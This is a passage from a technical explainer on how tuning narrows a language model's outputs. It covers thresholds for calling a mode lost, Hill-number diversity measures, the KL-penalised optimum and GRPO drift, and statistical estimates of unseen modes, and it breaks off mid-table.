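# Measuring mode suppression in tuned language models: entropy, support size, semantic diversity and the effective number of modes

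## What it means for a tuned model to lose a mode

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then tune it to follow instructions, suit human raters or get checkable answers right. Mode suppression is a narrowing of the model's output after this tuning, in which some kinds of answer become less common or disappear.

After tuning, a model may produce a mode less often or not at all, and several of the most common statistics do not distinguish these outcomes. Telling them apart requires a few definitions, starting with how a language model produces text.

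### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process.

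Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and that after the words "my favourite fruit is the" the scores were 5 for "apple", 3 for "pear" and −10 for "carburettor". The probabilities are then about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00000027.

Two settings commonly change these probabilities before the sampler draws a token. Temperature divides every score by a number t. At t = 0.5, "apple" rises to 0.98 and "pear" falls to 0.018. At t = 2, the two fruits move closer together, to 0.73 and 0.27, but "carburettor" also rises about 1,500-fold, to 0.0004. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other setting, top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales what remains. With p = 0.95 and t = 1, the sampler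 keeps both fruits and can never produce "carburettor", while at t = 0.5 it drops "pear" too.

Holtzman and colleagues truncated the distribution because sampling from the untouched probabilities of GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 model, produced incoherent text. They blamed the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together receive too much probability. Searching for the most probable continuation instead produced repetitive loops.

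The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion.

Post-training changes the model itself, whereas temperature and top-p change only how outputs are sampled from it. It starts with a base model, which has only been pretrained and whose probabilities imitate the text it learned from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train this model on example answers. In preference tuning, they use judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is correct, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The resulting tuned model still turns scores into probabilities through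 a softmax, but the scores are different. Any effect tuning has on the range of a model's answers comes from moving probability from some outputs to others.

### Modes, support and two ways to narrow

Since every long string is improbable, single strings are a poor unit for asking what a model has stopped producing. "The answer is 42" and "It comes to 42" are different strings, and nobody would mourn the loss of one of them. A mode is a class of outputs that count as the same answer under a stated rule, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it. (In ordinary statistics a mode is a peak of a distribution. Here a mode can be very improbable and still be a mode.)

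Researchers choose when to count two outputs as the same mode, and the choice depends on the task. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of RLVR on mathematics and other checkable problems, treats all chains of reasoning that reach the same verified answer as one class. This rule is convenient because a program can apply it, but under it a model could stop using every method except one without losing a mode. For open-ended text, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) splits responses into single claims and groups two claims together when a separate language model judges that each entails the other.

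For a given prompt, a model's support is the set of modes with probability above zero. Support loss means that a mode drops out of this set, while reweighting means that the modes' probabilities change but all of them stay in the set.

Suppose a prompt has ten acceptable kinds of answer, such as ten plots for a short story, and the base model gives each plot a probability of 0.1. One kind of tuning produces Model A, which gives a single plot a probability of 0.97 and splits the remaining 0.03 equally among the other nine, about 0.0033 each. Another kind produces Model B, which gives five plots a probability of 0.2 each and the other five a probability of zero.

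Model A's output is much more repetitive than Model B's, with about 97 of every hundred stories sharing the same plot. But Model A can still produce all ten of the base model's plots, so tuning has only reweighted them. Model B produces five plots equally often and has lost the other five.

### Why a claim of loss needs a threshold

Model B cannot exist quite as described. The exponential of any number is positive, so a softmax gives every token a positive probability, and the product of those probabilities is never zero except through numerical rounding. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the unreliable tail, where unrealistic continuations receive some probability, to this same property. Wu and colleagues point out that a model's support, strictly defined, is therefore the entire space of possible outputs. A base model and its tuned versions all have the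 same support, so no tuned model has lost a mode under the strict definition.

The zeros in Model B therefore have to stand for probabilities too small to matter, which requires choosing a threshold. Empirical support is the set of modes with probability above a stated threshold, and in practice a model loses a mode when the mode's probability falls below it. Wu and colleagues base the threshold on the number of samples they can draw. If a correct answer doesn't appear in 8,192 independent samples, they conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about 0.000366. Their definition covers only correct answers, so a model that stops giving wrong answers has not lost support under it.

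By that threshold Model A keeps all ten modes, since its nine minor plots are at about nine times the cutoff. Raising the threshold to 0.01 leaves A with only one of its ten modes, which makes it worse than B. Both thresholds are valid, but the lower one measures what a patient experimenter could find, while the higher one measures what a user might meet in a few hundred attempts. If a report of "lost" answers gives no threshold, readers can't tell which of these it concerns.

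Thresholds have a drawback too, because they can exaggerate small changes in probability and hide large ones. With a cutoff of 0.01, a mode that falls from 0.011 to 0.009 counts as lost, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.011 counts as kept. When the probabilities before and after tuning can be estimated, they are worth reporting alongside the kept-or-lost label.

Research on truncation gives another reason to distrust very small probabilities. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a smoothing term that spreads a little probability over all other tokens. On this account, any token with a probability above a small bound must belong to the true support, but a token below it may get all its probability from smoothing. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson,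 Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

Both results concern single tokens and a true distribution of text. That distribution has no obvious counterpart for a model tuned on rewards, so the results apply to modes only by analogy. The analogy is still useful. If a story plot and a page of random characters both have a probability of one in a quadrillion, saying that the model has kept the plot means very little.

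Samplers, unlike models, can set probabilities to exactly zero. Suppose that a single token decides which plot Model A will write. The most likely plot has a probability of 0.97, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the other nine. The same setting keeps all ten of the base model's plots, because nine of them add up to only 0.9. An experimenter who compared the two models this way would find ten plots against one, however many samples they drew, and could easily attribute the sampler's zeros to tuning. Wu and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so their counts describe each model together with those settings. In long chains of reasoning, truncation may not remove an answer entirely, since many different paths can lead to the same answer and some of them may still be available.

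### Hill numbers

Researchers can seldom list the probability of every mode before and after tuning, though that would be simplest, and they usually want one number to compare models by. Most often they use Shannon entropy, which is the negative of the sum, over all modes, of each mode's probability times the logarithm of that probability. Entropy is high when the next sample's mode is hard to guess and zero when only one mode is possible.

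People often misread entropy as a count. In the 2006 ecology paper *Entropy and diversity*, Jost compared two communities, one with eight equally common species and one with sixteen. The second is intuitively twice as diverse, but the entropies are 3 bits and 4 bits. Jost's remedy was to convert entropy into the number of equally common species that would produce it. The same conversion works for modes. The entropy of D equally likely modes is ln D, so a distribution with entropy H, measured in natural logarithms, is as diverse as e^H equally likely modes, and e^H is called its effective number of modes.

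The same conversion works for a whole family of diversity indices and always leads to one formula, the Hill number of order q:

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Here p₁ to pₙ are the nonzero probabilities of the modes, and the order q sets how much rare modes count. Three values of q matter most.

At order 0, every probability is raised to the power zero and becomes 1, so the sum equals the number of modes, which is the support size. A mode with probability 0.0001 adds as much to the sum as a mode with probability 0.9.

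The formula is undefined at order q = 1 because its exponent divides by zero, but it approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. This limit weights each mode in proportion to its probability.

At order 2, the formula becomes one divided by the sum of the squared mode probabilities. That sum is the chance that two independent samples fall into the same mode, so it depends mostly on the common modes.

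Raising q further gives rare modes even less weight. At infinite order, the Hill number depends only on the most probable mode and equals one divided by that mode's probability. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment that shares its title with Jost's article, explains that order 0 gives rare species the same importance as any other, while infinite order ignores them. When all modes are equally likely, the Hill number is the same at every order.

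For Model A, the squared probabilities add up to 0.97² plus nine times 0.0033², which is about 0.941, and one over 0.941 is 1.06. The entropy is about 0.20, and e^0.20 is 1.22. The full comparison looks like this:

| | Probabilities of the ten modes | Entropy (natural log) | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 each | 2.30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model A | 0.97 on one, about 0.0033 on each of nine | 0.20 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
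| Model B | 0.2 on each of five, zero on five | 1.61 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By entropy and the Hill numbers of order 1 and 2, Model A looks collapsed and Model B looks fairly well preserved. Only the Hill number of order 0 shows that B has lost five modes and A none. There is also no entropy threshold below which a mode must have been lost. A distribution with probability 0.578 on one mode and the rest shared equally among the other nine has almost exactly the same entropy as Model B, but it retains all ten modes.

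The higher orders are still useful. Wright and colleagues chose order 1 to compare the range of claims in different models' outputs because a plain count ignores how evenly the claims occur, and entropy, unlike an effective number, does not support statements such as "twice as diverse". By this measure, Model A has about an eighth of the base model's diversity, which fairly describes what its users would experience but does not show whether the model can still produce the other plots.

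In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) dismiss the Hill number of order 0 as an uninformative measure of diversity because it weights all species equally. Their own scores extend the Hill formula to use similarities between items, without grouping them first. The problem is worse for softmax models, because a literal order 0 would be identical before and after any tuning. It becomes informative once a threshold is applied and it counts the empirical support.

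The Hill number at every order also depends on the rule for deciding which outputs count as the same mode. Jost notes that if every species is split into two equal groups, such as males and females, the Hill number doubles at every order. The same would happen to the story plots if an experimenter counted happy and unhappy endings as separate modes and each plot had both equally often. At order 1, the base model would go from 10 to 20 and Model A from 1.22 to 2.44, with no change in either model. Comparisons between a base model and a tuned one therefore need to use the same rule for both.

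### Where "mode collapse" came from

Mode suppression is more often called mode collapse, an older term from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of one network that produces images and another that classifies images as real or generated. After training, the first network could often produce only a few kinds of image.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term "mode collapse" to tuned GPT models and started a long discussion on AI safety forums. It compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, with davinci, an untuned GPT-3 model. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly,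 with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

The original post was wrong about two things. It attributed the behaviour of text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported OpenAI's later disclosure that text-davinci-002 came from a supervised method, and that RLHF had produced its successor, text-davinci-003. Commenters also pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, because both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. The behaviour of text-davinci-002 was real, but the post could not show how much of the difference from davinci came from tuning.

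A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined mode collapse as a large rise in confidence and a fall in entropy. On that definition, the preference for 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003, and the base model did not consistently have higher entropy across a handful of prompts. One commenter objected that this definition could miss some mode collapse. They recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and whose per-token entropy might still look normal because there are many ways to word a story that leads to a wedding. Within a few months, the term was being used for both confident token predictions and a shortage of distinct meanings, which are both different from support loss.

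Conjecture looked at something close to the distinction between models A and B. If the tuned model had only become more confident, a higher temperature should have restored the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the output quickly became incoherent. Yet most of the top-ranked tokens at each step were still reasonable words, with probabilities shrunk to almost zero. That resembles reweighting more than loss, at least for single tokens on these prompts. It also shows why reweighting can be hard to undo, since a higher temperature makes nonsense, like "carburettor" in the fruit example, more likely along with the sensible alternatives.

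Given enough attempts, a user can draw a rare mode from Model A, and further training can then make it more common, because a reward can only strengthen an answer that the model produces. A mode with zero probability never appears among the samples, and Wu and colleagues observe that it therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, the signal by which reinforcement learning adjusts the model. A mode far below the threshold is nearly as hard to recover if training relies on the model's own samples. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of a missing plot could raise its probability from any starting point, but this would not show that the tuned model still had the plot, because the examples supply it.

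## What the theory of reward optimisation predicts about lost modes

Tuning may only make a mode rare, or it may push it below any practical threshold, depending partly on what the training rewards. For the most common training objective, the optimal tuned model has an exact formula, so anyone who knows the rewards can calculate what should happen to each mode before sampling.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

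In reinforcement learning, a reward r(y) scores each output y, and training raises the model's average reward. Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the tuned model for moving away from the base model. If a(y) is the base model's probability for an output and q(y) is the tuned model's, the KL divergence KL(q, a) is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The training objective is then

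J(q) = (average of r(y) under q) − β × KL(q, a)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the best q in a few lines. Multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × (log p(y) − log a(y) + log Z). After substituting this for the reward in J, the terms in log a(y) cancel, leaving

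J(q) = β × log Z − β × KL(q, p)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals p, so p is the unique optimum. The formula is much older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Dymetman notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s.

The formula for single outputs extends to modes. If every output in a mode has the same reward, summing their probabilities gives the same expression, with the mode's base probability in place of a(y). If rewards vary within a mode, the multiplier is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's outputs in that mode. When β is small, this average depends mostly on the highest-reward outputs.

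Since an exponential is always positive, the optimum keeps every mode that the base model has. Dividing the formula for mode i by the formula for mode j removes Z and shows how their ratio changes:

p(i)/p(j) = a(i)/a(j) × exp((r(i) − r(j))/β)

The table shows the optimum at four penalty strengths for the base model with ten equally likely story plots, assuming one plot earns 0.567 more reward than each of the others. The last column uses the threshold of 0.000366 from Wu and colleagues' 8,192 samples.

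| β | Favoured plot relative to each other plot | Probability of favoured plot | Probability of each other plot | Plots above 0.000366 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.093 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 290 | 0.97 | 0.0033 | 10 |
| 0.07 | 3,300 | 0.997 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10²⁴ | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1 |

At β = 0.1 the optimum is Model A. Weakening the penalty slightly to β = 0.07, with the same rewards, removes nine plots from the empirical support at once. At β = 0.01 every plot still has nonzero probability, but those nine are so unlikely that nobody will ever draw one.

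*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used β. With a penalty this weak, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by more than 10⁴³.

### Modes with equal reward

If two modes receive the same reward, the exponential in the ratio formula equals one, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model for every value of β. This case matters for RLVR, where correct answers usually all receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.

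Suppose the base model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3 and another 0.003, with the remaining 0.697 spread over wrong answers. As β shrinks, the probabilities of the wrong answers approach zero and those of the correct ones approach 0.990 and 0.0099. The rare answer is still a hundred times less likely than the common one, but its probability has more than tripled. Entropy would be misleading here, because the tuned model has an effective number of modes of only 1.06 even though tuning has made both correct answers more likely.

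Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model because it is the base model with the wrong outputs deleted and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. If the base model produces ten plots with equal probability and five of them pass the checker, the filtered model is Model B.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* that, for rewards of this kind, the exact optimum never lowers the probability of a correct mode. So if a correct answer becomes less likely under RLVR, the exact optimum of this objective cannot explain the drop.

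How much a given β suppresses wrong answers depends on the base model, so two studies that use the same β on different base models do not suppress them equally. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% correct outputs requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### Training without a penalty

Dymetman notes that some researchers recommend dropping the KL penalty for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward and may no longer have a unique optimum.

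The set of all distributions over a fixed list of modes is the probability simplex. For three modes it is a triangle, where each corner puts all the probability on one mode and each edge gives one mode zero probability. Average reward changes linearly across the simplex, so the distributions that maximise it form a face. This face is a single corner if one mode has the highest reward, or the whole edge between two corners if two modes tie for the highest reward.

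On that face, every mode with less than the highest reward has a probability of exactly zero. The modes that tie for the highest reward can have any probabilities that add up to one, so some of them can also have a probability of zero. If five of the ten plots pass the checker, Model B and a model that writes only one of the five are both on the face. Both get a perfect average reward, so the objective ranks them equally.

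Even with a tiny KL penalty, the optimum preserves the base model's ratios among the correct modes. If there is no penalty, the result of training depends on the starting point, the step size and the outputs it happens to sample. A softmax model never assigns a mode exactly zero probability, so whether a mode counts as lost also depends on the chosen threshold.

### One formula, two verdicts

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the formula for the optimum to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. If the starting model gives every possible step a positive probability, so does the optimum, and they conclude that the error-writing model cannot collapse to a "deterministic or low-support distribution".

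GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective is designed to produce mode collapse. They call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward samples have a high probability. When the penalty is weak, even small differences in reward leave some of these samples with a low probability.

The two results are compatible because they concern different statistics. Juneja and colleagues count modes with probability above zero, which gives the Hill number of order 0 with no threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every good answer is common, which is closer to counting modes above a high threshold.

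The first guarantee is of almost no use for finding lost modes, as Juneja and colleagues' settings illustrate. They set the KL penalty and an additional entropy bonus to 0.01 each. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with both terms present, the reward is divided by their sum, here 0.02. The error-writing model receives a reward of 1 for an error its opponent misses and 0 for one its opponent detects. An error that always succeeds therefore gains a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, over one that always fails. The second error stays in the support but will practically never be sampled. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty shrinks.

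GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion also needs a qualification, because they count it as collapse when one of two equally rewarded answers is much more probable than the other in the base model and remains so after tuning. The tuned distribution is narrow, but the imbalance existed before tuning, so comparing the two models would show no change in the ratio of the answers' probabilities.

### Experiments with known modes

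To test the formula, GX-Chen and colleagues built a toy model that outputs a single token from a set of 100. They chose the reward and the reference probability of every token, so they knew exactly where the modes were. The reference distribution stands in for the base model in the penalty. They then trained the model for 3,000 steps with 32 samples per step.

One version had a common mode with a reference probability of about 0.017 and a reward of 0.75, and a rarer mode with a reference probability of about 0.0026 and a reward of 1. The ratio formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.132, with the common mode more likely under stronger penalties and the rarer one under weaker penalties. In the trained models, the rarer mode did become the more likely one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. In another version the modes had equal rewards, and the rarer one remained less likely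 at every β tested.

These runs confirm the formula under favourable conditions. The toy model started with all 100 tokens equally likely, so it sampled every mode many times early in training. Tuning a real model starts from the base model, which samples some modes only rarely from the first step.

The researchers' next experiment was closer to real tuning. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded either number equally as long as the answer had the right format. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should match the starting model's. But with penalties from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model was more likely to produce, but some settled on 2. No value of β in the formula can make the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the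 more likely one, so something other than the optimum determined the outcome of these runs.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that follows from the ratio formula. They gave each good answer a bonus equal to β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was than a common good answer. At the optimum, this bonus exactly cancels the starting model's imbalance. Many runs with the bonus learned to produce 1s and 2s about equally often.

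Ordinary tuning did less obvious damage on open-ended questions, where nobody knows the full list of modes. The researchers tuned Qwen3-1.7B, already a chat model, with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. The average number of distinct answers among ten to the same prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. A score based on the similarity of embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while a score for variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497.

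### Why training can go further than the optimum

Training moves a model in small steps, each based on a small group of sampled answers. Fan and colleagues analysed what such a group does to the modes it happens to miss. Each sampled answer receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Correct answers get positive advantages and wrong ones negative. If mode i has advantage Aᵢ and appears Nᵢ times among G samples, their formula for its new probability is

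new probability = base probability × exp(Nᵢ × Aᵢ / (β × G)) / Z′

where Z′ again makes the probabilities add up to one. For a mode that doesn't appear in the group, Nᵢ is zero and the exponential is one, so its probability is simply divided by Z′. Whenever Z′ is greater than one, all the missing modes shrink by the same proportion, whether or not they are correct. Fan and colleagues prove that this happens in a mixed group if even the least likely correct mode in it had a higher base probability than any of the wrong ones. In other words, it tends to happen on questions that the model already answers fairly well.

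Suppose a base model gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.6, a rare correct answer 0.02 and a wrong answer 0.38. A group of eight samples will miss the rare answer about 85% of the time. If the group contains five common correct answers and three wrong ones, and β is 1, the rare answer's probability falls from 0.020 to 0.016. The exact optimum for the same advantages would raise it to 0.030. The next group is slightly less likely to contain the rare answer, which can start a feedback loop.

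Fan and colleagues present their formula as the maximum of the group's objective. As they write it, that objective has no maximum, because it rises without limit as the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero. The formula is still exact for a single gradient step of size 1/β from the base model, if each mode has its own adjustable score. It is therefore safer to read the formula as a description of one step than of where training ends.

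Sampling the rare answer once would not fully protect it. If it had been one of the five correct answers in the group, its probability would still have fallen, to 0.0193. A mode's score changes in proportion to how often the mode appears, so the common answer gains more from the same reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this effect by removing sampling noise altogether. For a softmax model trained on average reward with no penalty, they prove that

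rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

where aᵢ is now mode i's reward minus the model's average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, so the more common one pulls ahead. In the example above, a is 0.38, and the log-ratio of the common answer to the rare one grows at a rate of 0.38 × (0.6 − 0.02), or about 0.22 per unit of training time. Over a period short enough for the probabilities to stay roughly constant, the log-ratio drifts linearly and the ratio itself grows exponentially.

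Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable. Their abstract says the log-ratio moves linearly with the difference in reward, but their theorem multiplies each reward term by a probability, which is why modes with equal rewards can drift apart. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because *a* shrinks towards zero, and it doesn't occur if every mode has the same reward. Steady exponential growth in the ratio is therefore not a good forecast for a whole training run.

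A KL penalty opposes the drift, but its effect on a mode's score is also multiplied by the mode's probability. Once a mode is very rare, the penalty therefore does little to restore it, and a small group of samples will usually not include it. This may be why so many of the runs with 1s and 2s collapsed despite the penalty.

Several small experiments show the same pattern. In one, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. If all 42 paths had stayed equally likely, the second destination would have received a sixth of the visits. Under GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy reached both destinations early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time. Dividing each reward by how often its destination appeared in the group kept the policy visiting both.

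They also compared the two methods on language-model tasks with a complete list of valid answers. In a causal inference task, ordinary GRPO recovered 16% of the valid answers, compared with 44% under the corrected reward. They didn't include the untuned model, so we can't tell how many of the missing answers GRPO had lost and how many were hard to find from the start.

Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier that could correctly label a Persian cat as either "Cat" or "Persian". With every group size and method of calculating advantages they tried, it settled on one of the two labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups only delayed this. Training on Persian cats also reduced accuracy on Siamese cats, which were not in the training data. If language models behave similarly, they could lose modes on prompts outside the tuning data.

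A model may also lose diversity because of limits on what it can represent. Dymetman studied sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which makes 27 sequences, and rewarded those whose first and last tokens matched. The trained model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, so random sampling did not cause this collapse. A model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when trained from the base model with a very weak penalty, but starting from a moderately tuned model greatly reduced the collapse.

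### What these accounts predict for measurements

If tuning reaches the optimum, the logarithm of each mode's tuned probability divided by its base probability equals r/β − log Z. Plotted against reward, the modes of a prompt should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1/β. Modes with equal rewards should all change by the same factor, however rare they were in the base model. Under RLVR this means that every correct answer rises by one common factor and every wrong answer falls by another. (If the training algorithm rescales rewards for each prompt, the slope changes but the line stays straight.)

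Among modes with equal rewards, losses from drift and small groups should instead fall mainly on those that were rare in the base model. Repeating the training with a different random seed may also change which mode dominates, as it did with the cat labels.

For RLVR, one check for lost modes doesn't require a list of them. Dymetman shows that filtering out the base model's wrong answers gives a KL divergence of −log A from the base model, where A is the share of its outputs that are correct. If half are correct, the divergence is 0.69. A tuned model that is always right but has a KL divergence of 3 from the base model has moved 2.31 further than filtering requires. Some of that excess may come from changes in wording rather than lost answers, because the divergence compares whole strings.

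Entropy can fall in both patterns, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. The probabilities of individual modes can distinguish them, but these are hardest to estimate for the rare modes that matter most. Even without tuning, some rare modes that appear in one sample from the base model will be missing from a second.

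## How many samples it takes to tell a rare mode from a missing one

Suppose an experimenter draws two samples of 100 stories each from Model A, which has one dominant plot and nine rare ones. On average, the first sample contains 3.6 of the ten plots, and 1.8 of those don't appear in the second. This difference comes from sampling alone, but if the second sample had come from a tuned version of the model, tuning would seem to have removed about half of the plots found in the first.

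### When a mode never appears

If a mode has probability p, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The same expression underlies pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Each rare plot in Model A has a probability of 0.0033, so 100 samples have a 72% chance of missing any particular one. It takes about 900 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular rare plot, and about 1,550 to have the same chance of seeing all nine.

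If a mode doesn't appear in n samples, this calculation can also give an upper bound on its probability. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The mode's probability is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The threshold of 0.000366 that Wu and colleagues gave for 8,192 samples is 3/8,192. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

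The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. A mode with probability 1/(100n) is absent from a sample of size n about 99% of the time, so we can't distinguish it from a mode with zero probability. Showing that a mode's probability has fallen below one in a million takes about three million samples, and even then it might be one in ten million rather than zero.

The rule also applies only to one mode that the experimenter chose in advance. If a model has 100 modes with probability 3/n each, a sample of size n will miss about five of them by chance.

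Comparing two models adds another source of error. If a rare mode has the same probability in both, each of its appearances is equally likely to fall in either of two equal-sized samples. A mode that appears only once will therefore be in the base model's sample half the time, so its absence from the tuned model's sample is weak evidence of a difference. If the mode appears five times, all five will fall in the base model's sample by chance only once in 32 times. That result is fair evidence that the mode has become rarer in the tuned model, but not that it has disappeared.

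Experimenters often choose which modes to follow by looking at what the base model produced, which makes rare modes seem to decline even when their probabilities haven't changed. A rare mode that appears in a sample is usually over-represented there. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives the average observed frequency of a mode that appears at least once as p/(1 − (1 − p)^n), where p is its true probability and n is the number of samples. For a rare plot in Model A at 100 samples, that is 1.2%, about three and a half times its true probability. An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the modes from one base sample and measuring their frequencies in a fresh one.

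### How much probability the sample has missed

Although a sample can't reveal which modes it lacks, the modes that only just made it in carry information about the rest. The missing mass is the total probability of all modes that the sample doesn't contain. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of singletons, or modes that appear exactly once. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method for codebreaking during the Second World War. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, recount that Turing never published it but allowed Good to do so.

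It works because an output's mode is missing from the other n − 1 outputs only if that output is a singleton. The share of outputs that would have been new to the rest of the sample is therefore f₁/n, which is a good guess at the chance that the next output will be new.

A sample of 100 from Model A contains 2.16 singletons on average, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass averages 2.16%, close to the true average of 2.15%. An estimate from a single sample is less accurate. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.61/n, which at 100 samples means a typical error of up to eight percentage points. For Model A, the same analysis gives a typical error of 1.7 points, nearly as large as the missing mass itself. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to search for better formulas, but this only reduced the mean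 squared error to roughly 80% of Good–Turing's.

Subtracting the missing mass from one gives the sample coverage, the share of the model's probability that belongs to modes already seen. Ecologists often use a refined estimate that also involves f₂, the number of doubletons, or modes that appear exactly twice. In the form given in *On species richness and rarefaction*, it is

coverage ≈ 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

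With Model A's average counts, this comes to 97.9%, even though the sample still lacks more than six of the ten plots. Model B's coverage at 100 samples is practically 100%. Coverage measures how much probability is missing, and the same 2% could belong to one mode or to many.

### Estimating the number of unseen modes

The statistician Anne Chao proposed the most widely used estimate of how many modes a sample has missed:

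unseen modes ≈ f₁²/(2f₂)

The formula is easiest to understand when all K rare modes are equally likely, so that each appears λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, about Ke^−λ of them never appear, Kλe^−λ appear once and Kλ²e^−λ/2 appear twice. Squaring the number that appear once and dividing by twice the number that appear twice gives exactly the number that never appear.

Chao's formula underestimates the number of unseen modes when the rare modes have unequal probabilities. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) explains this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the formula, applied to expected counts, can never exceed the expected number of unseen modes. The estimate is therefore best treated as an approximate lower bound.

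For a fixed sample size, Chiu and Chao multiply the formula by (n − 1)/n and add the number of modes seen. Samples from Model A contain 3.56 modes on average, of which 2.16 appear once and 0.36 appear twice, giving an estimate of about 10. Samples from Model B contain five modes, with almost none appearing only once, so the estimate is 5. The estimates correctly rank Model A above Model B, even though Model A has the lower raw count (3.6 against 5).

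The figure of 0.36 doubletons is an average, and any real sample contains a whole number of them. About 69% of samples of 100 from Model A contain none, which would make the formula divide by zero. For this case, Chiu and Chao replace f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. The table shows some results that single runs can produce.

| Rare plots in 100 samples from Model A | Chance | Plots seen | Chao's estimate |
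|---|---|---|---|
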